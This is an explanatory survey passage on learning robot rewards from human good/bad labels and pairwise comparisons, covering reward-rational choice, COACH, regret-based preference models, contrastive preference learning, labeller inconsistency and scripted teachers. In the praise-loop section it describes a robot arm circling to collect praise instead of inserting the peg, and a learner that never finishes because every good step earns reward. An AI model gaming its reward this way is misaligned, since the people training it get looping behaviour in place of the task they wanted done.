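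Binary labels lost on two datasets, both with only middling behaviour, where a clip's label should depend more on which clip it happens to be compared with. But they won by 76 to 57 on the third dataset of this kind, which doesn't fit that explanation. The learning algorithm also averages over similar states, which may correct many of the arbitrary labels. Xu and colleagues show that, for any single pair, fitting a reward model to these labels pushes it in the same direction as fitting it to the comparison. However, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes less as the predicted gap between the clips grows, while the labels keep pulling the rewards towards +1 and −1 even when the person found the two clips nearly equal.

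### One model for both answers

Both conversions lose information, but labels and comparisons can be fitted together without converting either. In 2020, Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed a general way to do this, called reward-rational choice. They treat each kind of feedback as a choice among options, and assume that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. In a comparison, the options are the two clips. When a person approves or disapproves of a clip, the options are that clip and an imaginary second clip of the behaviour she expected. The return of the imaginary clip is her threshold. If it is 4, she approves of C with probability e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴), the same 88% as before.

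Both kinds of answer now depend on the same rewards, so a fitting procedure can add their losses. Suppose the person labels B and C and gives the three comparisons that rank the four clips. At the true returns, the labels add 0.25 to the loss and the comparisons add 0.64. If the model raises every return by 10, the comparisons still add 0.64, but the labels add 8.0. The comparisons determine only the differences between the clips' returns, so the overall level has to come from the labels.

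The designer also has to decide how much to trust each kind of answer. Bıyık does this for demonstrations and comparisons by multiplying the rewards by a separate rationality coefficient, β, for each. With a β of 0.5 for labels, the chance of a "good" label for C falls from 88% to 73%, and a surprising label has less effect on the fit. If the labels' β is too high, mistaken labels can outweigh sound comparisons. The shared formula doesn't determine the right coefficients or keep the threshold fixed.

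Asking for both answers gives an exoskeleton two pieces of feedback on each new walking pattern without any extra walking. *ROIAL* (2020), a method that Bıyık's thesis also describes, learns which patterns suit a person wearing Atalante, a powered lower-body exoskeleton. The patterns vary in step length, step duration and two pelvis angles. After trying each one, the wearer labels it, for example, as "bad", "neutral" or "good" and compares it with the previous one.

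The labels are meant to minimize how many bad patterns the wearer tries, because these can feel uncomfortable or unsafe. The comparisons then rank the patterns within each category.

The system considers trying a pattern only if the pattern's estimated reward plus ε times the uncertainty of that estimate is above the boundary of the "bad" category. Suppose the boundary is 4, the estimate is 3.5 and the uncertainty is 1. The system still considers the pattern if ε is 1, since the total is 4.5, but avoids it if ε is −1, since the total is then 2.5. By setting ε, a designer can choose how much discomfort to risk for the sake of learning.

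Bıyık's experiments fix the boundaries between categories in advance, because estimating them during learning can take a lot of computation. These boundaries may be wrong for a wearer who tolerates more or less than the designer assumed.

### Which answer to ask for first

White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and switching to comparisons later, which would avoid the class imbalance that builds up as the robot improves. The count for 100 clips also supports starting with ratings, because labels let the person avoid ranking bad attempts. But if every early attempt is bad, the labels are just as unbalanced at the start, and the robot may need comparisons then too.

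Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a robot gains the most information by collecting demonstrations first and asking for comparisons afterwards. The robot can use the demonstrations to choose better comparisons, whereas earlier comparisons wouldn't change the demonstrations. The proof doesn't apply to labels, because a robot can also choose which clip to have labelled. For example, it could ask for comparisons throughout and request a label whenever it was unsure where the threshold lay.

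### General-purpose reward models

Some reward models meant to work for many robots and tasks also use both labels and comparisons. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer, a vision-language model released in March 2026, on more than a million trajectories from people and 21 types of robot. From a video and a written instruction, it estimates how far the task has progressed at each frame and whether it has succeeded. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better.

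The training loss is the sum of one loss for each of these outputs. Progress labels are easy to produce for a successful demonstration, because a frame halfway through can count as 50% progress. This doesn't work for a failed attempt, because the robot may pick up a marker, drop it and start again. Liang and colleagues therefore use failures in comparisons, where they only need to know that a successful attempt at the same task was better.

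Robometer was trained on comparisons that no person made. Some pair a success with a failure, or a higher progress score with a lower one. Others pair a video that matches the instruction with one of a different task, or a normal video with a version that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work. Robometer's results are therefore evidence about training a model on comparisons, not about how well people compare videos.

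Liang and colleagues tested what the comparisons add by training versions without them. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, to measure how well each version ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Labels alone would score 0.67 on the four clips, because four of the six pairs would be in the right order and two would be tied. They also measured the gap between the final rewards for successes and failures. The simulated tasks and the new robots and scenes in this table come from separate experiments, and neither set of test videos was in the training data.

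| Training | Simulated tasks: τ | Simulated tasks: gap | New robots and scenes: τ | New robots and scenes: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels, no comparisons | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Comparisons and failed attempts added | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The second row is the clearest evidence for comparisons, because they improved the ranking even without failed attempts in the training data. The third row adds new videos as well as new comparisons, so some of its improvement may come just from seeing failures. A model could also learn from failures through success labels, but the table doesn't show how well that would work.

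In a separate test, Liang and colleagues removed only the success output. On new robots and scenes, τ fell from 0.64 to 0.60 and the gap from 0.32 to 0.27. The success labels therefore helped a little even though the model already had progress labels and comparisons. Every version kept the progress labels, so these tests don't show what comparisons could do without them.

How the model learned from comparisons mattered at least as much. Robometer processes both videos together before it predicts a preference. When Liang and colleagues instead had it score each video separately and fitted the scores with the Bradley–Terry loss, τ was only 0.33, about the same as with no comparisons. They think processing both videos together lets the model compare them directly, and that separate scores are harder to keep on a common scale.

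Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to improve a policy for a real robot arm moving a bowl from a tall dish rack to the table. The success rate rose from 20% to 85% after about 40 minutes of practice. With RoboReward, a model that scores progress from 1 to 5, the success rate reached 55%. RoboReward often gave a score of 5 when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake.

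During practice, Robometer's progress estimates served as the reward, and an attempt ended when its estimated chance of success exceeded 60%. In a two-stage task, the same success estimate determined when the system moved from putting corn in a pot to putting on the lid. Both decisions require an absolute judgement of a single attempt, which a preference between two videos doesn't provide.

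## What quantity the person is assumed to judge

A person who calls a robot's move good may mean that it finished the job, that it earned some reward in itself, that it was the right thing to do in that position, or only that it was better than what the robot usually does. The robot should learn something different in each case, even though the person's answer is the same.

Suppose each step of the peg task gives a reward of −1 and inserting the peg gives a reward of 10. From one position, the arm can go straight to the hole in 2 steps, for a return of 8. It can also take a 4-step detour, for a return of 6, or wander for 8 steps, for a return of 2. At first the arm always wanders when it is in this position, though it behaves well everywhere else. Later it learns to go straight. The table shows five things a person could be judging when she sees the arm start the detour.

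| What the person judges | While the arm usually wanders | Once the arm usually goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: is the peg in? | No | No |
| Return so far | −1 | −1 |
| Long-run value of the move, if the arm then does its best | 6 | 6 |
| Advantage over current behaviour | 6 − 2 = +4 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| Regret against the best behaviour | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 − 6 = 2 |

Success labels record the outcome. PREC, rating-based reinforcement learning and the usual form of the Bradley–Terry model all assume that people judge the reward collected within the clip. TAMER always takes the action with the highest predicted approval, which in effect treats approval as long-run value. In the last two rows, the person is assumed to compare the move with a standard of behaviour, and a move with a reward of −1 can look good by that standard.

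### When a robot adds up praise

Knox and Stone's "positive circuit", in which the arm keeps circling to collect praise and never inserts the peg, comes from adding up feedback as reward. From the rim, each loop gives −1 for backing away and then +1 for each of two forward moves, for a total of +1. Inserting the peg also gives +1, but it ends the episode.

The discount factor determines whether circling or inserting the peg is worth more. At 0.7, circling forever is worth about 0.3 starting from the rim, so the arm inserts the peg. At 0.9, circling is worth 2.6. At 0.97, it is worth 10.4, so the trainer would have to praise the insertion more than ten times as strongly as the approach to get the arm to finish.

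She could also give −2 for backing away, which cancels the praise for the two forward moves. But she would then need a penalty to cancel the praise in every possible loop, and someone reacting to one move at a time has no reason to track these totals. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) object that treating feedback as reward makes the trainer responsible for leaving no loopholes. Their evidence that such loops often arise includes a 2015 study by Mark Ho and colleagues on how people teach with rewards and punishments.

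### The same move, judged differently

If praise is a comment on a move, interpreting it still requires knowing what standard the person used. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether that standard depends on how the learner already behaves. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green squares, and told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and the good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

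After every move, participants set a slider between −50 and 50, labeled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The dog was actually following a script. It behaved as described for two rounds, then took the alright route in the third regardless of what it had done before, so everyone saw the same first move in that round.

Participants who had been watching a bad dog gave this move +9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 from those who had been watching an alright dog and −10.8 from those who had been watching a good dog. Tiredness can't easily explain why people reward a move after bad behaviour and punish it after better behaviour, though it could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as a learner improved.

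The results count against any model in which feedback depends only on the move, but they don't match the advantage exactly. The alright dog was doing what it always did, so the advantage of its move was zero, yet participants punished it. The good dog had got worse, so under the advantage model it should have received the harshest feedback, but its average feedback was slightly milder than the alright dog's (the difference was not statistically significant). Participants seem to have rewarded improvement while also judging the dog against the shortest route, which they had been told to teach.

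### COACH: feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), assumes that the person's feedback expresses the advantage. An older method, from 2015, has the same acronym but does not treat her signals as advantages. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes that method as using her signals to correct the policy directly and adjusting the size of each correction with a learned prediction of her feedback.

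In the 2017 method, the policy gives each action a probability, which depends on a set of adjustable numbers θ. After feedback f on action a in state s, the algorithm changes these numbers by

Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a|s)

where α is a small constant that sets the speed of learning, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which θ must move to make the action more likely. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. The method needs no reward model. If f equals the advantage on average, these changes raise the expected return until the policy reaches a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it.

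The advantage also changes as the arm's behavior changes, which suits a trainer. While the arm always wanders, going straight has an advantage of 8 − 2 = 6. Once the arm goes straight half the time, its average return is 5 and the advantage falls to 3. When it always goes straight, the advantage is zero and the trainer can stop pressing the button. She can also praise the detour while it is an improvement and discourage it later. In TAMER, praise and later criticism of the same move are contradictory examples of one fixed quantity.

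TAMER and COACH can respond differently to a small positive signal. Suppose TAMER predicts a signal of 5 for staying still and 3 for moving forward, and the trainer gives +1 when the robot stays still. TAMER lowers its prediction for staying towards 1, and if the prediction falls below 3, the robot moves. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot. With COACH, any positive signal for staying makes the robot more likely to stay.

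### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it chose to move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer, one of the researchers, used a games controller to send +1, +4 or −1, and taught the robot five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. One was to follow the ball, and another was to approach the ball when it was far away but back off when it was near.

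COACH matched each signal to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for reaction time. It also gave some credit to earlier actions. For +1 and −1, the credit halved about every half second further back. For +4, the credit took nearly four minutes to halve, so one press could reinforce almost everything the robot had done in a session.

The trainer used this to apply a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and finally gave +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it. COACH learned all five behaviours in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that combined separately taught parts, and it tended to forget old behaviours while learning new ones.

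This is more a demonstration than a fair comparison. The single trainer knew how COACH worked and gave the kind of feedback it is designed for. TAMER also had no way to credit a long history of actions, so its failure with the ball-and-cylinder lesson may be due to credit assignment rather than its assumption about what the feedback meant.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later adapted COACH to learn from raw images in the video game Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues showed that COACH can behave suboptimally whether the trainer's feedback represents the reward, the advantage, or whether the action fits the policy she wants, even though it was designed for advantage feedback. They proved that a variant called episodic COACH converges with all three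 kinds of feedback. This matters because a trainer may not know which kind she is giving.

### Return or regret in a comparison

Comparisons raise the same problem. Suppose the arm starts five steps from the hole, and each step still gives a reward of −1. In clip A the arm moves two steps closer, and in clip B it moves two steps further away. Both clips have a return of −2, so a Bradley–Terry model based on returns predicts that people will be evenly split, but most people would surely choose A.

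Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead. The regret of one step is

V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

where V*(s) is the return that the best behaviour would get from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a and behaving as well as possible afterwards. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps. The model keeps the logistic curve but puts regret in place of return, which Knox and colleagues call partial return because it covers only the clip:

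P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(regret_B − regret_A)))

If actions have no random effects, the regret of a clip simplifies to V*(start) − (return in the clip + V*(end)). Both clips start five steps away, where the best possible return is 10 − 5 = 5. Clip A ends three steps away, where the best possible return is 7, so its regret is 5 − (−2 + 7) = 0. Clip B ends seven steps away, where the best possible return is 3, so its regret is 5 − (−2 + 3) = 4. Under the model, A has a 98% chance of being preferred.

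The two models can also rank the same two clips in opposite orders. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the car hits it. The second shows a car that was about to crash steering away and only scraping the wall. If a crash has a reward of −50 and a scrape −5, the first clip has the higher return, because the car hasn't hit anything yet. But its regret is 50, because the car started out safe and can no longer avoid the crash. The second clip's regret is zero, because a scrape was the best outcome still possible.

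This distinction should also matter for good/bad labels. If people judge regret, they may call a skilful recovery good even though its return is low, and PREC would then wrongly learn to reward the scrape.

### What 50 people preferred

Knox and colleagues tested the models on a simple delivery game. A van moves around a ten-by-ten grid, gaining 50 for reaching its destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. Most moves subtract 1 or 2, coins add 1, and roadblocks subtract 1. Online participants learned these values as amounts of money and practised driving the van before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

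They scored each model by its average cross-entropy loss on answers it had not been fitted to. Guessing gives 0.69, partial return gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. A loss of 0.57 is what a model would get by giving every actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. The improvement is real but modest, and a great deal of the variation remains unexplained. (Some participants answered that the clips were equally good, which no model can score better than 0.69 on.)

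The more direct evidence comes from pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. Within these pairs, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, which suggests that where the clips began and ended also affected their choices.

The choice of model also affected what the van learned. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one, though the regret model's policy usually earned slightly more. Some of the answers were included only to help the partial-return model, whose policies did worse than random driving without them.

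The people in this study knew the true reward because the researchers had taught it to them, and the game was small enough that the best behaviour could be computed. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to work out, so the model did well even though its assumption was partly false. A novice watching a robot assemble electronics might be even less able to recognise good decisions.

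### What regret reveals about the reward

Assuming that people judge by regret also helps determine the constant added to the reward at each step, which comparisons of equal-length clips can't determine if people judge by return. If an extra 0.1 per step made waiting the best behaviour, inserting the peg would have positive regret, and the model would predict that people prefer clips of waiting. Their actual choices would be evidence against the extra 0.1.

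Random outcomes also create ambiguity. Suppose forcing a stiff peg works half the time and otherwise jams it. A jam gives a reward of −10, and leaving the peg alone gives 0. The average reward for forcing it is 0.5 if success gives 11, and −0.5 if success gives 9. A person who compares returns without error ranks success first, leaving the peg alone second and a jam third in both cases, so the robot can't learn from her answers whether to take the risk. A person who compares regret prefers clips of forcing in the first case and clips of leaving it alone in the second, regardless of whether forcing worked in the clip.

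Knox and colleagues use a gamble like this in their proofs. They show that if people judge by regret, their unlimited preferences over all possible clips determine a reward function with the right optimal policies. Return-based preferences don't always do this. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), argues that partial return is rarely an accurate model of preferences over clips longer than one step, but also that regret doesn't describe everyone.

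If people judge regret but the algorithm assumes they judge return, the fitted "reward" is the optimal advantage, which is regret with its sign reversed, as the follow-up's title describes. A robot that maximises it can still learn the right behaviour, because the best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages. But the fitted values may be off by a constant. If every good step gets +0.5, the robot collects more reward by continuing to take good steps and never finishing, as in a praise loop.

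### Contrastive preference learning

Fitting a regret model is difficult because the best possible behaviour changes every time the estimated reward changes. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid this by learning the policy directly. They use a form of reinforcement learning in which the robot earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In that setting, the optimal policy π* and the optimal advantage A* have a simple relationship:

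A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s)

Here α sets the size of the bonus for variety. Because regret is the advantage with its sign reversed, the chance of preferring clip A can be written using only the policy's probabilities:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(L_A − L_B)))

L is the sum of log π(a|s) over the steps of a clip, with later steps discounted. Fitting minimises the usual cross-entropy loss, which makes the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected clips.

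Suppose each clip has two steps, α is 1 and there is no discounting. The policy gives the actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in clip B 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.2 and 0.1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%. If she prefers A, fitting increases A's product relative to B's. Fitting cannot add a constant to the log-probabilities of all the actions in a state, because their probabilities must add up to 1.

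With limited data, the policy could fit the comparisons while giving high probability to actions that appear in no clip. Hejna and colleagues therefore give rejected clips less weight, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour. They also usually first train the policy to imitate all the clips.

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated manipulation tasks, including opening a drawer and picking an object out of a bin. The clips came from policies that succeeded about half the time. The table shows their reported success rates, averaged over the six tasks, in percent. The middle method fits a reward model to the comparisons and then uses that model to train a policy.

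| Input and comparisons | Imitating preferred clips | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot state, all pairs of 2,500 clips | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| Camera images, all pairs of 2,500 clips | 53.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| Robot state, 10,000 pairs from 20,000 clips | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| Camera images, 10,000 pairs from 20,000 clips | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

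The largest gain, in the first row, needed more than three million comparisons, which only a script could supply. With images and 10,000 comparisons, the two main methods performed nearly equally well. Contrastive preference learning was still simpler, with less than a quarter as many parameters, and it trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the other method.

The script also judged clips by regret, so these tests show how well the method works when its assumption is true. Hejna and colleagues ran a smaller test with 100 or 500 human preferences on each of four datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots. They first trained a model to predict the person's choices and used it to label many more pairs. Their method beat the reward-model method on three datasets but lost 48 to 72 on the fourth. They suggest that the person who labelled that dataset followed rules planned in advance,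 which may not have matched regret. If so, the method can do worse when people judge something other than regret.

### Usual behaviour or best behaviour

Research on both labels and comparisons thus suggests that people judge what a robot does against what it could have done, as well as by the reward it earned. But COACH uses the robot's current behaviour as the standard, while the regret model uses the best possible behaviour. These standards are the same only when the robot already behaves optimally.

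The difference affects whether old answers remain useful. In the peg example, the detour's advantage falls from +4 to −2 as the arm improves, while its regret stays at 2. A stored "good" label based on advantage therefore becomes misleading, even if the person's goals haven't changed. Reusing labels from early in training requires knowing whether the person was judging advantage or regret.

The choice of standard does not always affect a comparison. While the arm wanders, going straight has an advantage of 6 and the detour 4. Once the arm goes straight, the advantages are 0 and −2. The difference is 2 in both cases, as is the difference in regret. A person comparing two moves from the same position should therefore give the same answer by either standard, as long as the arm behaves equally well afterwards. This is another reason to start both clips from the same state. If they start in different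 states, the robot's usual behaviour may be poor in one and good in the other, and the two standards can favour different clips.

### Teaching people to fit the model

Researchers can also try to change how people answer so that their answers fit what the algorithm assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game. They aimed to change how people turned what they wanted into a choice, without changing what people wanted.

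First, people saw each clip's partial return or regret next to it. Their choices became more consistent with whichever quantity they saw, and the rewards learned from those choices were generally better. This shows that people can adjust what they judge, but the method is no use in practice because calculating the correct numbers requires already having the reward function.

Training people to calculate one of the quantities also worked, with ten people in each group. Those who learned about regret gave answers that led to better policies. Those who learned about partial return followed that model more closely, but their answers led to worse policies, which the researchers attribute to the ambiguities of partial return.

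When people then moved to a different game with a spaceship, those who had learned about partial return still shifted towards it, but those who had learned about regret answered much as untrained people did. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation had tired them. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already followed regret more closely than people taught about partial return followed partial return.

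The easiest method was to change the question. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second question moved answers towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. The third moved them towards regret, but with only nine people in each group, the shift could have been due to chance. The second and third questions both led to good policies more often than the first, which was neutral.

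The wording of the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to judge the reward in the clip plus the van's prospects at the end, including any luck. Instead, the question moved answers significantly towards regret, which leaves out luck.

All these experiments used grid games whose rewards the participants had already learned, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave robotics to future work. They also suggest asking people to judge both return and regret, and keeping the answers separate. For example, winning a lottery has a better return than losing it, but buying the ticket was a mistake when judged by regret. A robot that forces stiff pegs would need to know both how bad a jam is and whether the attempt was worth the risk.

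## How consistently people label and compare

The logistic model of good/bad labels assumes that a person keeps the same threshold for as long as her labels are in use, and that she mislabels a clip less often the further its reward is from that threshold. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person comparing two clips makes fewer mistakes the further apart their rewards are.

One way to test a person's consistency is to ask her the same question twice. If she gives her usual answer with probability p each time, independently, her two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². They match 82% of the time at p = 0.9 and half the time at p = 0.5, when she is guessing.

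### The same 100 clips, labelled twice

Yu and colleagues asked 90 online workers to judge a humanoid robot that was trying to press a green button. Each worker watched 200 three-second clips, each showing one movement of the arm. The second hundred clips repeated the first hundred in the same order. Half the workers labelled each clip good or bad, and the other half scored each clip from 0 to 10. Nobody told the workers about the repetition, and three roboticists who tried the study beforehand did not notice it.

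The binary labels matched on 76.3% of repeats. If every clip were equally hard to judge, people would have departed from their usual label about one time in seven. Some may have been clicking carelessly, since Yu and colleagues screened out automated accounts but did not ask for experienced workers.

For 15 of the 45 binary labellers, the share of "good" labels differed significantly between the two halves. The statistical test ignores which clip got which label, so with two possible answers it compares only that share. After correction for running many tests, someone who calls about half the clips good would have to change that share by more than 20 percentage points to count as significantly different. Random slips would leave the share about the same, and the clips were the same in both halves, so either these people's thresholds or their attention changed.

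Smaller shifts were common too. With "good" counted as 1 and "bad" as 0, the average label rose by more than 0.05 for 23 people, fell by more than 0.05 for 10 and stayed within that range for 12. Slips at the rate above would shift the average by more than 0.05 for roughly a quarter of people, but as often down as up. Yu and colleagues think people may have expected the robot to do well because the task was simple. Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers become stricter as a learner improves. Here the robot didn't improve, and more people became lenient than strict, so a designer can't correct for drift by assuming it always goes one way.

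On average, a binary labeller's answers also differed significantly from those of 58.1% of the others. This figure comes from the same kind of test, so it too measures differences in strictness. Two people who called the same number of clips good would count as alike even if they chose different clips.

### What a moving threshold does to the reward

Suppose two people judge clips by the same returns, but one has a threshold of 2 and the other a threshold of 6. A clip with a return of 6 has a 98% chance of a "good" from the first person and a 50% chance from the second, which averages to 74% when their labels are pooled. A model fitted to the pooled labels with a threshold of 4 would estimate the clip's return as about 5 instead of 6. Pooling therefore makes the estimated returns of clips near the threshold too close together, although it keeps them in the right order if both people label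 the same mix of clips.

The model can rank clips in the wrong order when the two people label different ones. If the strict person sees only a clip with a return of 5, and the lenient person sees only a clip with a return of 3, the chances of "good" are 27% and 73%, so the model ranks the worse clip higher. The same thing can happen with one person if her threshold rises from 2 to 6 while the robot's clips improve from a return of 3 to 5. Her chance of labeling a clip "good" then falls from 73% to 27%, which makes the robot seem to be getting worse.

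A designer can give each person a separate threshold in the model. This adds one parameter per person, but a fixed threshold can't account for someone whose standard changes over time.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, STEADY, sorts each person's scores into a high group and a low group, putting each new score in whichever group makes the two more distinct. It gives more weight to scores far from the opposite group. The boundary between good and bad therefore depends on how each person uses the scale.

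To test this, they trained a separate TAMER model on each person's answers and ran each model ten times on the real robot, where the return could range from −50 to 14. Scores processed with STEADY gave an average return 4.2 points higher than binary labels. Using a fixed threshold of 5 for everyone's scores gave a return 5.0 points below STEADY's. A threshold that followed the average of the last 20 scores gave a return 6.1 points below STEADY's, so a threshold can also adapt too quickly.

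People repeated their exact score for a clip only 25.2% of the time (77.7% if a difference of up to two points counts as a match). Even so, the scores, suitably processed, were more useful than the answers people repeated more consistently. A high repeat rate is reassuring, but people can also repeat an answer consistently because it leaves out detail that would have helped the robot.

### Labels people volunteer

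Those workers had to answer after every clip, whether or not they had an opinion. A person working beside a robot could instead speak up only when something bothers her. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) compared these two ways of giving feedback in virtual reality in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Participants sorted crates in a simulated workshop while a humanoid robot fetched and carried for them, crossing the paths of two other robots. They answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One group could open the question whenever they liked, while the other saw it after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. Of the 48 people who finished, four gave no answers and were left out of the analysis, leaving 23 who volunteered answers and 21 who answered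 on request.

The volunteers gave 5.24 answers each on average, and 78% of those answers were positive. The people who answered on request gave 9.22 each, and 93% were positive. These averages imply roughly 1.2 negative answers per volunteer and 0.6 per person in the other group, so the volunteers seem to have complained more even though they answered less often.

Volunteered labels also tracked perceived safety, measured by a questionnaire after the session, more closely than the other group's labels did. In the fitted model, one extra unit on the normalised safety score nearly tripled the odds of a thumbs-up among volunteers and hardly changed them in the other group. The difference between the two slopes was 1.0, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so it is fairly clear that the slope was steeper for volunteers, but uncertain by how much.

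Coroiu and colleagues give two reasons why the requested answers may have been so positive. The question appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, when people may have been in an approving mood. The wording may also have discouraged complaints. The robot stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so its distance was always "sufficient" to avoid a collision, even when it felt too close. Asking at a random moment, or asking about comfort, might have produced less positive answers.

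Participants completed the questionnaire only once, at the end, so the result shows that people who felt less safe complained more, but not that each complaint matched a frightening moment. Coroiu and colleagues also compared the labels with how close the robot had come to colliding with the participant in the preceding five seconds. Volunteered labels seemed slightly more sensitive to this distance, but the interval for the difference included zero. They didn't train a robot on either set of labels.

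A person can volunteer a label as soon as something concerns her, because she needs only to have seen that event. A comparison needs a second event, which could be one she remembers, as when exoskeleton wearers in ROIAL compare each walking pattern with the one before. In a workshop, though, the system would have to identify which earlier moment she had in mind. Normally it replays two recorded clips later, when she is looking at a screen and the robot is no longer coming towards her.

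As with TAMER, though, it is unclear what the person means when she gives no feedback, so a model fitted only to the moments she chose to judge learns little about the rest.

### Simulated teachers with human failings

Much of the evidence for comparison methods comes from scripts that always choose the clip with the higher true return. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wrote scripts that make mistakes. They added two settings, β and γ, to the Bradley–Terry formula for a choice between clips A and B:

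P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(S_A − S_B)))

S is the clip's return, except that each reward is multiplied by γ once for every step left before the end of the clip. β is a rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the teacher guesses, and as β grows she becomes perfectly reliable. B-Pref changes one thing at a time from the perfect teacher:

| Failing | What the scripted teacher does |
|---|---|
| Random error | Chooses by the formula with β = 1, so errors concentrate on close pairs |
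| Slips | Reverses one answer in ten, however different the clips are |
| Short memory | Uses γ = 0.9, so late steps count for more |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both returns are below a minimum |
| Ties | Calls two clips equal if their returns differ by less than a set amount |

Only the random-error teacher behaves as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Slips and short memory violate the assumption in different ways. For a teacher with short memory, the first step of a 50-step clip counts for about 0.6% as much as the last. She would almost ignore a peg that scrapes the board at the start, and would do so every time she saw the clip, so asking her again wouldn't reveal the problem.

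Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two simulated walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from teachers who gave correct answers, including those who skipped pairs or declared ties. They often did badly when teachers made random errors or slips. Both methods fit the same model that the teacher with random errors follows, so using the right model of the errors doesn't make up for the information lost to them.

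On the hardest walking task, teachers who declared ties or skipped pairs were more useful than the perfect teacher, who always chose. A forced choice between two nearly equal clips labels one as better, and the reward model may then learn to reward some irrelevant detail that differs between them. Some studies still force a choice. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people compared a total of 500 pairs of clips per task, showing a simulated arm pressing a button or opening a door, and the interface had no tie button.

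### How well the scripts stand in for people

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared the perfect script with a large crowd on three tasks: standing, walking and running with a simulated two-legged robot. Fifty people judged each pair of clips and could choose either clip, call them equal or say they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the crowd's preference. People answered questions in ten rounds, the first of which used the same 200 pairs for all three tasks.

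The scores in the table are the robot's return as a share of its return when trained directly on the benchmark's reward. The last two rows are averages over the long period of training after the final round.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round answers on which crowd and script matched | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| After the first round: crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After the first round: script | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
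| After the last round: crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round: script | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The crowd taught the robot better than the script did at first, but worse by the end. Metcalf and colleagues think the crowd's early advantage came from ties, which the script never gave. This explanation fits the B-Pref result. They say the crowd did worse later because the clips became more similar as the robot approached the target behaviour. People find it harder to pick the better of two similar clips, while the script can detect any difference in return.

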